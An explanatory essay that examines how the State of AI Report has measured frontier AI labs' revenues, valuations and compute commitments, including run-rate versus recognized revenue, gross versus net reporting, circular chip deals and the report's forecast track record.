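# How the State of AI Report Has Tracked the Revenues, Valuations and Compute Spending of Frontier AI Labs

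## What the report is and what its financial figures measure

The State of AI Report is a free annual slide deck about developments in artificial intelligence. Nathan Benaich produces it with his venture capital firm, Air Street Capital. Recent editions cover research, industry, politics and safety, and end with forecasts for the next twelve months. The industry section describes what AI companies earn, what investors pay for shares in them, and what the companies and their suppliers spend on chips and data centers. Much of it concerns the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

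Benaich wrote the first edition, published in June 2018, with Ian Hogarth, an entrepreneur who later chaired the British government's AI safety body. They produced five editions together, the last in 2022, and Benaich has led the work alone since then. His *State of AI Report*, the project's reference page, lists him as sole author from 2023 on, but others have contributed. Air Street Capital (2023) thanked three of its staff for their part in that year's edition, and one of them, Alex Chalmers, appears under "About the authors" in Benaich and Chalmers's *State of AI Report 2024*. For 2026 the firm advertised for a research assistant to make charts and check facts, offering up to $3,000 for about 30 days' work. The ninth edition appeared on 8 October 2026 and has 244 pages. The eighth had 313, according to the list of editions in Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report*.

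### Where the numbers come from

Through all nine editions, OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies with no duty to publish accounts. The report's figures for their revenue therefore come either from company announcements or from journalists whose sources have seen the numbers. Epoch AI, a research group with its own database of lab finances, also relies on company disclosures and press reports, and its main press sources include The Information, Bloomberg and the Financial Times. Such figures are good enough to show a lab's rough size and direction, but they are poor on exact dates and definitions. For this reason, *An update on AI's most important number*, an Epoch newsletter (You and Bye, 2026), warned readers not to take its own growth calculations literally.

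The headline revenue figure in *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) is $105 billion, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by late summer, up from about $30 billion at the start of the year. You and Bye had given the same two numbers on 27 August. This is weak confirmation, since both sources presumably rely on the same few announcements and leaks.

Figures from earnings releases are more reliable, because companies with shares on a stock exchange publish results every quarter and face legal penalties for false ones. Chip sales at Nvidia or spending at Microsoft therefore come from the company's own books. But earnings releases also include figures about the future. The 2026 edition's $733 billion for the year's spending by four American hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centers) is guidance, which means management's forecast. CoreWeave, a firm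 that rents out AI chips, reported 1.5 gigawatts of active power at the end of June and 4.2 gigawatts of contracted power in August, but only the active power was running. Compute commitments, which are contracts or announced plans to buy computing capacity over several years, may also cover capacity that doesn't exist yet.

A third kind of source is a firm that can see other companies' transactions. Ramp, which supplies corporate cards and expense software, measures what share of its American business customers pay for an AI product in a given month. The 2025 edition's much-repeated figure of 44%, up from 5% in 2023, comes from this data. Benaich's reference page presents it as the share of "US businesses", but it covers only businesses that use Ramp. Benaich (2026) has since pointed out in *AI adoption in 2026* that Ramp's data miss free tools and purchases made elsewhere, and that a payment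 does not establish that anyone uses the product. He compares Ramp's 55.9% for September 2026 with a nationally representative survey by the US Census Bureau, in which 19.8% of businesses reported using AI in the two weeks before they answered. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the populations, periods and questions all differ, but the Census figure is the better starting point for American business in general.

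Data from Stripe, which processes online payments, and Standard Metrics, which collects start-ups' financial data for their investors, measure revenue rather than adoption. The 2026 edition uses Standard Metrics data to compare companies with $1 million to $20 million in annualized revenue. At the 75th percentile, companies built around AI grew 256% in a year, while those that added AI to existing software grew 90%. Three quarters of the companies in each group grew no faster than these rates. The choice of statistic also makes a large difference in Stripe's data. Tedeschi (2026), in *Introducing the Stripe AI Index*, found that revenue across nearly 20,000 AI businesses rose 103% in the year to early November 2026, while the median business grew 41%. He adds that companies also earn money outside Stripe, so his index cannot replace audited accounts.

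### What the money terms mean

An *annualized run rate* is revenue from a recent short period, usually a month, scaled up to a year. *Recognized revenue* is what a company books in its accounts for a completed period. The two can differ widely in a fast-growing company. For example, a hypothetical lab that earns $100 million in January and 10% more in each following month would earn about $285 million in December. Its run rate would be twelve times that, or $3.4 billion, but its recognized revenue for the year would be $2.1 billion. If the growth continued, the lab would earn $6.7 billion the next year, so the run rate would be a poor guide to that year too. A one-off payment of $50 million in December would add $600 million to the run rate, because it would also be multiplied by twelve.

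Another complication arises when customers buy a lab's model through a cloud provider such as Amazon. The provider takes the customer's money, keeps a share and passes on the rest. Under *gross reporting* the lab counts the full payment as its revenue and records the provider's share as a cost. Under *net reporting* it counts only the part it receives. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a customer pays $100, the provider keeps $30, and the lab spends $40 on running the model:

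| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's revenue | $100 | $70 |
| Provider's share, as a cost | $30 | – |
| Cost of running the model | $40 | $40 |
| What the lab has left | $30 | $30 |
| Margin (what is left, divided by revenue) | 30% | 43% |

Reporting revenue gross rather than net makes a lab look bigger but less profitable per dollar of sales, though its finances are the same either way.

Anthropic reports sales through cloud providers gross and OpenAI reports them net, as You and Bye explain in a note, so the two labs' totals are not directly comparable. Both methods can comply with US accounting standards, because the treatment depends on which company controls the product before the customer gets it, and contracts differ. You and Bye put Anthropic's run rate at $65 billion by the end of July 2026 and OpenAI's at over $40 billion in August. Converting one basis to the other requires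 knowing how much of Anthropic's business passes through cloud providers and what share they keep. If half of it did and they kept 30% (both made-up percentages), Anthropic's net figure would be about $55 billion, still ahead of OpenAI's. Larger percentages would narrow the gap further. The $105 billion total adds Anthropic's gross figure to OpenAI's net figure, which Benaich's launch summary does not mention.

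The same uncertainty can affect comparisons between two figures for a single company. In late September 2026, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026) gave OpenAI a run rate far above the one You and Bye gave a month earlier. Without knowing whether both figures count sales through partners in the same way, a reader cannot tell how much of the difference is growth. Until recently OpenAI also passed 20% of its revenue to Microsoft, and some form of that arrangement continues through 2030, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*.

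A *post-money valuation* is the value a funding round implies for the whole company, including the new money. If an investor pays $10 billion for 5% of a hypothetical lab, the lab's post-money valuation is $200 billion. The lab has received $10 billion, and the other $190 billion is extrapolated from the price of the 5% stake.

*Capital expenditure*, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. The frontier labs have rented much of their computing, so the same machine can appear twice in a report like this one, as capex when a hyperscaler buys it and as an operating cost when a lab pays to use it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) cites reports that OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 would exceed $15 billion. Adding that bill to the hyperscalers' capex would count some of the same hardware twice.

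Benaich describes the frontier in 2026 as a "three-lab race" between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but his revenue total covers only Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its Gemini models earn money through search advertising, consumer subscriptions and cloud contracts, and Alphabet's accounts do not separate out the models' share. Claims about which frontier lab earns the most from its models can therefore compare only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google Cloud's revenue, Alphabet's capex and the number of Gemini users are rough substitutes for the missing figure. Cloud revenue includes ordinary storage and hosting, as well as fees from other AI companies that rent Google's machines. Capex measures investment rather than sales, and many Gemini users pay nothing.

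### Independence and the author's investments

Air Street presents the deck as independent. The firm contrasts it with "vendor-sponsored reports" on the State of AI Report's *About The State of AI* page, and Benaich's reference page says that no AI vendor or lab sponsors it. There is no reason to doubt this, but Benaich has a financial stake in the subject because he makes his living by investing in AI companies, in amounts from $500,000 to $10 million. Kahn (2024), writing in Fortune, described him as the firm's "solo general partner", so the person who edits the deck also picks the investments. Earlier editions were also written by investors. *State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2021) introduced Hogarth as an angel investor in more than 100 start-ups.

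Benaich openly discloses that he is an investor, but he is less systematic about disclosing which companies he has a stake in. In the summary of the 2026 edition, he writes that he has invested in AI companies since 2013, and he names five holdings. Four of them (Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs and Odyssey) appear in a passage where he argues that robotics is close to a breakthrough and cites new systems from Wayve and Odyssey as evidence. The fifth, Profluent, appears in the passage on biology. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a review of the 2025 edition for the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that Benaich "acknowledges unspecified conflicts of interest".

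In the blog post *The State of AI Report 2025*, Dubach (2025) went further and wrote that authorship by a venture capitalist "obviously comes with a lot of bias". His example was a finding that 95% of professionals use AI at work or home, which came from an open survey of about 1,200 AI practitioners. His complaint about the sample is fair, but it does not show that a financial interest biased the result. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the five holdings Benaich names, and outsiders can check most of the revenue figures because other people published them first. A financial interest is more likely to affect the report's tone and its choice of what to include. An investor in AI start-ups gains when other investors believe that demand for AI is real and growing, and Benaich calls the labs' revenue "astonishing" in his summary of the year. In *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), the developer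 community PyTorchKR warned its Korean readers that the edition mixes a good deal of first-person investor opinion with its evidence. It also found that almost every number on the companion web pages has a caveat about what it does not measure.

### The forecast record

Each edition since 2019 has graded the previous year's forecasts, so there is also a record of the authors' judgment. According to an audit page on the State of AI Report website, a forecast should name an event, a threshold and a deadline, so that anyone can check it after about a year. A forecast is a hit if it came true in full, a partial if it got the direction right but failed a specific condition, such as the size of the event, and a miss otherwise.

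As of July 2026, the State of AI Report had graded 59 forecasts from its 2018 to 2024 editions, with 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses. That is a hit rate of 53%, or 59% if a partial hit counts as half. With partial hits counted as half, the forecasts were much more accurate on industry (75%) than on investment (38%). Counting only full hits, seven of ten industry forecasts and one of four investment forecasts were correct. The October 2026 edition graded the ten forecasts from 2025 and counted only two hits, which lowered the full-hit rate across all 69 forecasts to 48%.

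The investment score of 38% looks low for a publication about money, but it rests on only four forecasts, and turning one miss into a hit would raise it to 63%. The categories are also loose. A failed forecast that investment in humanoid robots would trail off counts under industry, and moving it to investment would lower the investment score to 30% and raise the industry score to 83%. The audit attributes the misses mostly to timing, and singles out deals and market values that the State of AI Report predicted within twelve months but that came years later or never.

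Air Street grades its own forecasts and advises readers to treat those it marks as partial "with appropriate suspicion". Some of the hits also warrant caution. According to the audit, nobody edits a forecast's wording after publication. Yet the full scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, has a note on a 2023 forecast that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for inference (running a trained model to answer requests). The 2024 deck broadened "acquires" to "acquires or builds" and counted the forecast as a hit. One small outside check on the verdicts comes from the forecasting site Metaculus, which asked its users *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020). It settled the question at five, the same number of hits that the audit lists for that year, so those verdicts have at least not changed since.

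It is hard to tell whether 53% is a good score, because the published forecasts don't include probabilities and there is no way to work out how many should have come true. According to the audit, a coin flip is the wrong benchmark because most of the forecasts concern unlikely events, and that seems right.

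## The editions of 2018 to 2024: rising costs and the question of margins

The finances of the frontier labs seem to have been a minor subject in the first five editions. Benaich's short summaries of these editions give no figures for training costs, DeepMind's accounts or the early funding of OpenAI and Anthropic, though those for 2018 to 2020 list only section titles. The 2021 summary mentions record venture funding, but for AI companies in general.

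In 2021 Hogarth and Benaich predicted that Anthropic would publish work on the level of GPT and AlphaGo and become a "third pole" of research on artificial general intelligence (AGI). This scientific forecast was wrong. A year later they turned to funding, predicting that one of the five largest American technology companies would invest more than $1 billion in a company working on AGI or open-source AI. Microsoft invested a further $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023.

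The State of AI Report also marks as correct another 2022 forecast, that more than $100 million would go to "dedicated AI Alignment organisations", citing the up to $4 billion that Anthropic raised in September 2023. This is generous, because Anthropic does safety research but also trains frontier models, which is where much of such money goes.

### 2023: money for chips

Benaich's reference page sums up the 2023 edition with the phrase "compute is the new oil". In the deck itself, the phrase had a question mark and was a joke about Gulf states moving on from buying footballers to buying chips. A Saudi university had reportedly bought more than 3,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and G42, an Abu Dhabi firm, had agreed to buy up to $900 million of systems from Nvidia's rival Cerebras. Nvidia's data center revenue was better evidence for the slogan. It reached $10.3 billion in one quarter, up 171%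 from a year earlier.

Generative AI companies had raised $18 billion by 2 October 2023. Benaich called these funding rounds "GPU bills" (after the chips that train and run the models), because frontier labs were selling shares to pay for cloud computing. He calculated that without this money, investment in AI start-ups would have fallen 40% from the year before.

A few deals probably made up most of the total. Microsoft's $10 billion would be more than half of it, if Benaich counted the deal in full, and Amazon's commitment of up to $4 billion to Anthropic would be another fifth. Air Street Press' *Welcome to the State of AI Report* (2023) called 2023 "the year of corporate venture", because venture capital firms had not led many of the largest rounds. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, another Anthropic backer, all sell cloud computing, so part of their investment could return to them as revenue.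 The $18 billion is therefore a poor measure of customer demand.

Benaich was doubtful about customer retention. He reproduced a chart from the venture firm Sequoia in which ChatGPT, the video tool Runway and the chatbot service Character.AI kept a smaller share of their users than YouTube, Instagram, TikTok and WhatsApp. He also wrote that OpenAI was "ripping past" revenue targets that had met with scepticism a year earlier, and asked how long this would last and at what cost.

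A year later, Benaich (2024) declared the retention question "answered definitively" in *Welcome to State of AI Report 2024*. The new edition had data from Ramp, the expense-software company. *State of AI 2024*, a blog post that describes many of the edition's charts, reports that 63% of business customers in the 2023 cohort were still paying for AI products after 12 months, against 41% of the 2022 cohort (Bhavsar, 2024). That is a large improvement, but "definitively" is too strong, because more than a third of the newer customers had left within a year and Sequoia had measured the habits of consumers rather than businesses.

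### 2024: Nvidia's gains and OpenAI's losses

In June 2024, Nvidia became the third American company to reach a market value of $3 trillion, after Microsoft and Apple. To show how well its shareholders had done, Benaich calculated what the $6 billion invested in rival chip start-ups since 2016 would have been worth if investors had bought Nvidia stock on the same days instead. By 9 October 2024, the Nvidia stock would have been worth $120 billion, or 20 times the original sum. The start-ups, among them Cerebras, Groq and Graphcore, were worth $31 billion, about five times the sum.

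Nvidia was picked for this comparison with hindsight, and the two values are not equally reliable. Nvidia's shareholders could have sold at the quoted price, whereas a private start-up's value is mostly an estimate from its last funding round. Still, the gap is so large that there is little doubt about who had gained most from the AI boom so far. It doesn't show whether the companies buying Nvidia's chips would earn their money back.

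Some analysts thought they would not. Benaich called them a "vocal minority" and gave three of their reasons: GPUs were no longer so scarce, few companies had reliable revenue from AI products, and even big tech's building plans were too small to justify Nvidia's valuation. His only reply was that the market was ignoring them and seemed closer to the view of the investor James Anderson, who thought Nvidia could be worth "double-digit trillions" in a decade. This reply is weak because the sceptics were disputing the market's judgment.

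Under the heading "But where's the revenue…?", Benaich charted AI companies' revenue multiples, which are their valuations divided by their annual revenue. Bhavsar gives the multiples as 568 for Character.AI, 24 for OpenAI and 15 for Anthropic, and *AI in 2024* (2024), a Telegram post, adds 238 for the image-model company Stability AI. In *AI Valuations May Be Coming Down to Earth*, Palazzolo found an average multiple of 83 for eight prominent AI companies, usually based on annualized revenue. Benaich noted that many of the start-ups had no identified path to profitability but that revenue at the biggest model providers was starting to grow.

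OpenAI's multiple was already out of date when the deck appeared, because eight days earlier, on 2 October 2024, the company had announced that it had raised $6.6 billion at a post-money valuation of $157 billion. An article republished by CryptoRank put the new multiple at 46 and the previous valuation at $80 billion. Dividing each valuation by its multiple gives revenue of $3.3 billion before the round and $3.4 billion after it, so almost all of the increase in the multiple came from the higher share price.

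The next slide, "…and where's the margin?", is the edition's most direct treatment of whether frontier development pays. Benaich wrote that OpenAI's revenue would triple within a year but that its losses were mounting because of training, inference and staff costs. Press reports from the time supply the amounts:

- Ma (2024), in *OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales*, reported on financial documents that The New York Times had seen.
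- *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet*, which draws on reporting by The Information, put OpenAI's likely spending for the year at about $4 billion on inference and $3 billion on training and data.

Even without salaries, the two computing bills add up to $7 billion, nearly twice the $3.7 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected. The bills already include a discount from Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, which charged it about $10.30 an hour for an eight-GPU server when the cheapest public price was $13.64.

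The $4 billion figure for inference may have been too high. *OpenAI lost $5 billion in 2024*, a later forum post that also relies on The Information, gives revenue of about $4 billion for the year and only $2 billion for running the models. If the higher figure is right, OpenAI spent about as much on inference as it earned, so more sales on the same terms would not have reduced its loss. With the lower one, it kept about half of its revenue after inference, and the loss came from training, staff and other costs. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?*, which covers a later period, similarly finds that running models probably has a decent gross margin, but that OpenAI's operating margin, which also includes staff and marketing costs, was likely close to zero.

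Benaich was right that losses were mounting, but OpenAI's were shrinking fast relative to its revenue. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, puts OpenAI's losses at $540 million in 2022, $1.5 billion in 2023 and $5 billion in 2024. Air Street gives revenue of $28 million for 2022 and an expected $3.7 billion for 2024. On these figures, OpenAI lost about $19 for every dollar of revenue in 2022 and about $1.35 in 2024.

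In the launch essay, Air Street Press (2024) wrote that "no path to profitability is in sight" as training runs began to cost hundreds of millions of dollars, if not billions. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic lose billions on AI development and operations* reported losses at Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

### Falling prices

Benaich also reported that the price of using strong models had fallen 100-fold at OpenAI and 60-fold at Anthropic. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI’s lead over other AI companies has largely vanished*, took the OpenAI figure to mean that GPT-4o cost a hundredth of what GPT-4 had cost at its launch in March 2023. But Benaich's deck puts o1-preview, another OpenAI model, at $60 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text) and at three to four times the price of GPT-4o, which would then cost $15 to $20. OpenAI launched the standard version of GPT-4 at $60, so the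 price fell three- or fourfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. A 100-fold fall fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller and weaker model that cost 60 cents.

The fall in model prices is not evidence that the labs were closer to making money, because a lower price helps a lab's margin only if its costs fall faster. Kahn attributes the decline mainly to engineers learning to run large models more efficiently and to price competition between labs with similar models. The launch essay left open whether efficiency or a price war was responsible, while Benaich's list of takeaways described cheaper models as part of a "corporate land-grab". Google cut the output price of Gemini 1.5 Pro by 76% within months, and would have had to sell just over four times as many tokens to earn the same revenue.

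### The dotcom essay

Soon after the 2024 edition, Air Street Press published a companion essay, *AI isn't the dotcom bubble*. It is far more confident in tone than the report's slides on revenue and margins.

The essay begins with research. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, had just won its creators a Nobel Prize, and AI was speeding up work in medicine and materials science. These advances show that the technology is useful, but useful technologies can still have bubbles. The essay mentions Britain's railway mania and the dotcom-era boom in fiber-optic cables, which both ruined investors but left valuable infrastructure.

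Its second premise is that AI already earns substantial revenue, whereas past bubble technologies "had little revenue to speak of". OpenAI expected $3.7 billion in revenue for 2024, up from $28 million in 2022. This is the strongest part of the case, but some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. The essay describes 62% of Fortune 500 companies as users of ElevenLabs, a voice-generation company, but the deck's figure was for companies with at least one employee using it. The essay also cites Stripe data on how quickly AI companies reach $30 million in annualized revenue. Stripe had selected its highest-revenue AI companies, as Benaich acknowledges on the edition's archive page, so the data don't show how likely a new start-up is to reach that level.

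The essay next notes that private AI companies grew in value even during the technology slump of 2022, whereas dotcom companies had collapsed swiftly. Benaich's 2023 deck suggests another explanation for this resilience. Listed AI companies had lost a third of their value after 2021, while private valuations had not yet taken a "haircut". A private company can usually avoid a new valuation until it next sells shares, so private valuations may have seemed stable partly because they were out of date. The essay also cites the effort that governments and academics were putting into AI safety, but they could have good reasons to prepare for a technology even if its shares were overpriced.

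The essay's last main premise is that AI companies get their money from different investors than dotcom companies did. It says small investors drove the dotcom boom, noting that in March 2000 the median institutional holding was about 26% in internet stocks and 40% in others. AI companies could stay private because wealthy investors and sovereign funds were willing to pay for their growth. If a company failed anyway, a pseudo-acquisition could return some of its investors' money. Air Street concluded from this that the chance of OpenAI or Anthropic failing to pay its bills anytime soon was "essentially zero", even if the labs took a while to sort out their economics. The premise fits the labs much better than AI investment as a whole. The 2024 edition valued AI companies at $8.9 trillion, of which $6.7 trillion was in public companies, whose shares anyone could buy.

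The prediction about the bills was correct, since both labs were still operating and raising money two years later. But it was a claim about their access to capital, not their profitability. OpenAI's $6.6 billion round would have covered about 16 months of losses at the 2024 rate, so the company could pay its suppliers during that time without making a profit. Air Street therefore did not contradict itself when it wrote in October that it saw no path to profitability and then dismissed the risk of unpaid bills. However, it could not use investors' willingness to fund the labs to refute talk of a bubble, because the claim behind such talk is that investors are paying too much.

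### Sequoia's argument about GPUs

Air Street took one opposing argument more seriously. In June 2024 David Cahn, a partner at Sequoia, had estimated how much revenue AI would need to justify the spending on chips. He started with Nvidia's expected annualized sales of about $150 billion and doubled them, because chips make up only about half the cost of a data center. He doubled the result again so that the companies using the computing power could earn a 50% gross margin. This came to $600 billion a year. OpenAI's expected revenue for 2024 was less than 1% of that.

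The essay questioned the assumption that chips are half the cost, but even if chips were the entire cost, the required revenue would be $300 billion.

Air Street argued more convincingly that overbuilding hurts some companies and helps others. The price of renting an H100 had dropped from $8 an hour to under $2 in a year, which helps AI companies that rent chips but makes it harder for owners to recover what they paid. Benaich's deck mentions a broker who paid $180 million for 4,800 H100s, or $37,500 each. Excluding electricity costs, a chip rented out around the clock would earn back that price in about six and a half months at $8 an hour, but would take more than two years at $2. Microsoft, Amazon and Google own huge numbers of chips and also finance the labs, which depended on such investment to pay their bills. Heavy losses on the hardware might leave these companies with less to invest,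 a possibility the essay does not consider.

### How the financial forecasts turned out

The 2023 and 2024 editions included five forecasts that bear on the labs' costs and funding or on Nvidia's position. The scorecard grades them as follows:

| Edition | Forecast | Verdict | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A group spends more than $1 billion to train a single model | Miss | "Not quite yet" |
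| 2023 | Financial institutions launch GPU debt funds to replace venture capital | Miss | No debt route yet |
| 2023 | The market for new technology listings reopens, with at least one major AI company | Partial | Cerebras had filed to go public |
| 2024 | A sovereign state's investment of $10 billion or more in a large US AI lab leads to a national security review | Partial | Gulf deals were for infrastructure, not direct investments in labs |
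| 2024 | Challengers fail to make a meaningful dent in Nvidia's market position | Hit | Nvidia remained dominant |

The verdict on the $1 billion training run looks right. OpenAI's $3 billion training budget for 2024 covered all its models and data, so it does not prove that any single run cost $1 billion. In its later audit, State of AI Report describes the forecast as "overtaken by events" but does not name the model or give a cost.

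Benaich's explanation for the second miss is odd, because he wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet gone "down the debt route" when his previous deck had reported that CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion to buy GPUs. Counting the forecast as a miss is defensible, since it specified dedicated funds, but the idea behind it was better than that result suggests.

The sovereign investment forecast, by contrast, was graded leniently, although *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* called the grading of the 2024 forecasts "tough but fair" and quoted the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who would have accepted a higher score. The forecast required a direct investment in a lab and a resulting security review, and the scorecard cites neither. Gulf governments did commit large sums to American AI, but through partnerships to build data centers.

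## The editions of 2025 and 2026: revenue growth and infrastructure commitments

Benaich had asked in 2024 where the revenue was, and he had a better answer a year later. Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report 2025* (2025) put the revenue of "AI-first" companies, meaning those built around AI, in the tens of billions of dollars. According to *The Year AI Went Industrial*, the report covered 16 AI companies that together had nearly $18.5 billion in annualized revenue in August. Most of that $18.5 billion probably went to OpenAI. You and Bye give OpenAI a run rate of $13 billion for the same month, so if the group included OpenAI, the other 15 companies shared about $5.5 billion.

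Besides reporting that 44% of businesses in Ramp's data paid for AI, Air Street Press (2025) gave an average contract of $530,000 and said that more than 80% of customers were still paying after 12 months. The 2024 edition had reported 63% for customers who started in 2023. Better retention helps AI vendors as a group, but customers can switch vendors while still paying for AI. In Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026), Anthropic's share of paying AI customers rose from 16.7% to 30.6% in one quarter, while OpenAI's fell from 36.8% to 35.2%.

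Air Street Capital's *2025 Year in Review* said that AI labs and listed AI infrastructure companies had added more revenue in 2025 than all listed subscription-software companies combined. This comparison overstates AI's lead because the AI total counts some money more than once. If a customer pays OpenAI, OpenAI pays a cloud company and the cloud company buys chips from Nvidia, the same dollar can appear as revenue at three companies.

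### Stargate: announced and operating capacity

The largest infrastructure plan in the 2025 edition was Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX. *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025) gave its size as $500 billion and 10 gigawatts over four years. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) instead gives a range, describing a plan to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029. The launch essay called Stargate a "mega-cluster" of 4 million chips, although the project consists of separate sites.

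One slide in the edition is titled "Announced capacity is not operating capacity". Before announced capacity can operate, a developer has to secure land, permits, money and a power connection, put up the buildings, and install and test the chips. A project can stall at any of these steps. Benaich reported that local opposition had blocked or delayed projects worth $64 billion, but cautioned that this money was not necessarily lost and did not translate directly into gigawatts. His 2026 summary cites a count of at least 45 blocked or delayed projects, worth nearly $68 billion, in the second quarter of that year.

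Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, illustrates the gap. State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* (2026) gives a target of 450,000 GPUs for the site. Oracle said in September 2026 that it had delivered 131,000 there in the previous quarter, and that six of the eight buildings had been handed over to the customer. The index lists these chips as "installing", since delivered chips may not be running yet. They amount to 29% of the Abilene target and about 3% of the 4 million chips in the launch essay. Both shares are minimums because Oracle's figure covers only one quarter.

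Benaich has a personal interest in this build-out. Air Street Capital lists Crusoe, which builds the Abilene site, and Lambda, which rents out Nvidia chips, among his angel and earlier investments. Neither company is among the five holdings he names in the summary of the 2026 edition.

Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) found that just under 5% of the Grace-Blackwell chips it tracked across the industry were in operation on 1 July 2026. Nvidia sells these chips for large AI clusters. The index counted 100,128 as deployed, 308,640 as being installed and 1.66 million as announced. The 5% was too low because the index treated about 110,000 chips at Colossus 2, a SpaceX data center, as still being installed. The October source list cites a June prospectus in which SpaceX said it had already brought 220,000 online. Counting those 220,000 as deployed raises the share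 to about 15%. The October index lists 550,000 deployed at Colossus 2, based on a post by Elon Musk.

### How a circular deal works

Air Street Capital also drew attention to the circular deals that were financing the build-out. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia announced that it planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, and OpenAI would use the money for data centers full of Nvidia systems, as Axios reported. UBS's *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?* put the cost of the planned 10 gigawatts at around $500 billion. If the stages were equal, and if chips made up half the cost of a data center (the share that David Cahn assumed in 2024), each gigawatt would work like this:

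1. Nvidia pays OpenAI $10 billion and receives OpenAI shares.
2. OpenAI, or a company that builds for it, finds another $40 billion from customers, lenders and other investors.
3. The builder spends the $50 billion on a data center, of which $25 billion goes to Nvidia for chips.
4. Nvidia books $25 billion in sales. The sales bring in cash for the next stage and support its share price.

Nvidia would in effect finance 40% of its own sale. The sale would still be real, because Nvidia would deliver working chips and most of the money would come from other sources. The deal resembles a large discount given in exchange for shares. Nvidia's sales could overstate independent demand, and if OpenAI runs into trouble, it could order fewer chips while Nvidia's shares in it lose value.

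OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended such arrangements by saying the whole industry had to come together during this phase of the build-out. OpenAI's deal with AMD, Nvidia's main rival, works in the opposite direction, since OpenAI, the customer, could end up with a significant stake in its supplier. In November 2025, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced their own partnerships, which Goldman (2025) treated as another loop in *The ‘loopification’ of AI is making me dizzy*.

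The Compute Index's source list gives these terms for OpenAI's largest agreements:

| Supplier | Size | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10 GW | Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion |
| Oracle | $300 billion | About 4.5 GW, part of Stargate |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Azure cloud services |
| Amazon | $38 billion, later expanded by $100 billion | Includes about 2 GW of Amazon's own chips |
| AMD | 6 GW | AMD's MI450 chips |
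| Broadcom | 10 GW | Chips designed by OpenAI, through 2029 |

The rows cannot be added to give a total, because an Nvidia chip in an Oracle data center could be counted in two of them. The Microsoft and Amazon agreements date from the weeks after the 2025 edition.

### Contracted gigawatts

In July 2026 the Compute Index added a measure of the capacity that frontier labs have contracted, starting with 26 gigawatts (GW) for OpenAI and 6 GW for Anthropic. The components in State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026) for 1 October add up to nearly 29 GW for OpenAI and a little over 13 GW for Anthropic. Anthropic's total more than doubled in three months mainly because it now includes up to 5 GW from Amazon, whose commitments the July version did not fully count. AMD contributed up to 2 GW of the increase.

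"Contracted" is too strong a word for much of this capacity. According to the index, most of the figures are ceilings, and OpenAI's 10 GW deal with Nvidia is a letter of intent, while its 10 GW deal with Broadcom is a term sheet. Both are usually preliminary documents, and the two deals account for 20 of the original 26 GW. The measure is therefore useful for seeing which suppliers a lab is working with, but not for estimating how much computing power it will have.

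### What the 2026 edition said about demand and finance

Benaich's main commercial claim in the 2026 edition is that inference is becoming a vast business. He argues that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) call a model repeatedly, and that lower prices make more tasks worth delegating. He cites an Epoch AI estimate that reaching a fixed benchmark score has become 47% cheaper every quarter since 2023, or about 13 times cheaper each year. At that rate, a lab that sold only one fixed level of ability would need about 13 times as much use each year to keep its revenue constant. The labs' revenue more than tripled in eight months, so customers must be using models far more, paying for stronger ones, or both.

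This supports the claim about demand, but the $105 billion covers the labs' whole businesses, including subscriptions, and does not account for the cost of running the models. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) estimated OpenAI's gross margin at 33%, after subtracting about $2.9 billion for serving 910 million free users. If both estimates refer to 2025, when OpenAI had revenue of about $13 billion, the margin without the free users would have been about 55%. On those numbers, paying customers more than covered the cost of running the models they used.

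Benaich also wrote that Nvidia is "cementing its role as the 'central bank for AI'", citing a market value approaching $6 trillion and a partnership with six financial institutions that aims to mobilize over $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Nvidia influences how easily other AI companies can raise money, much as a central bank influences lending, but it cannot create money to lend in a crisis. Its resources come largely from chip sales, which would probably fall in a downturn, just when its customers needed help.

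### Testing the $105 billion

The $105 billion is the sum of Anthropic's $65 billion, which You and Bye took from an Axios story of 17 August, and OpenAI's August run rate of $40 billion.

On 8 October, hours after Benaich published his summary, Mills (2026) put OpenAI's run rate at $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* reports that a source told Reuters the new figure was almost $50 billion. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) confirms that the company had previously indicated $70 billion for September. Mills's sources said the $70 billion counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Wheatley (2026) reported in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue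 is much lower* that AI stocks fell on the news.

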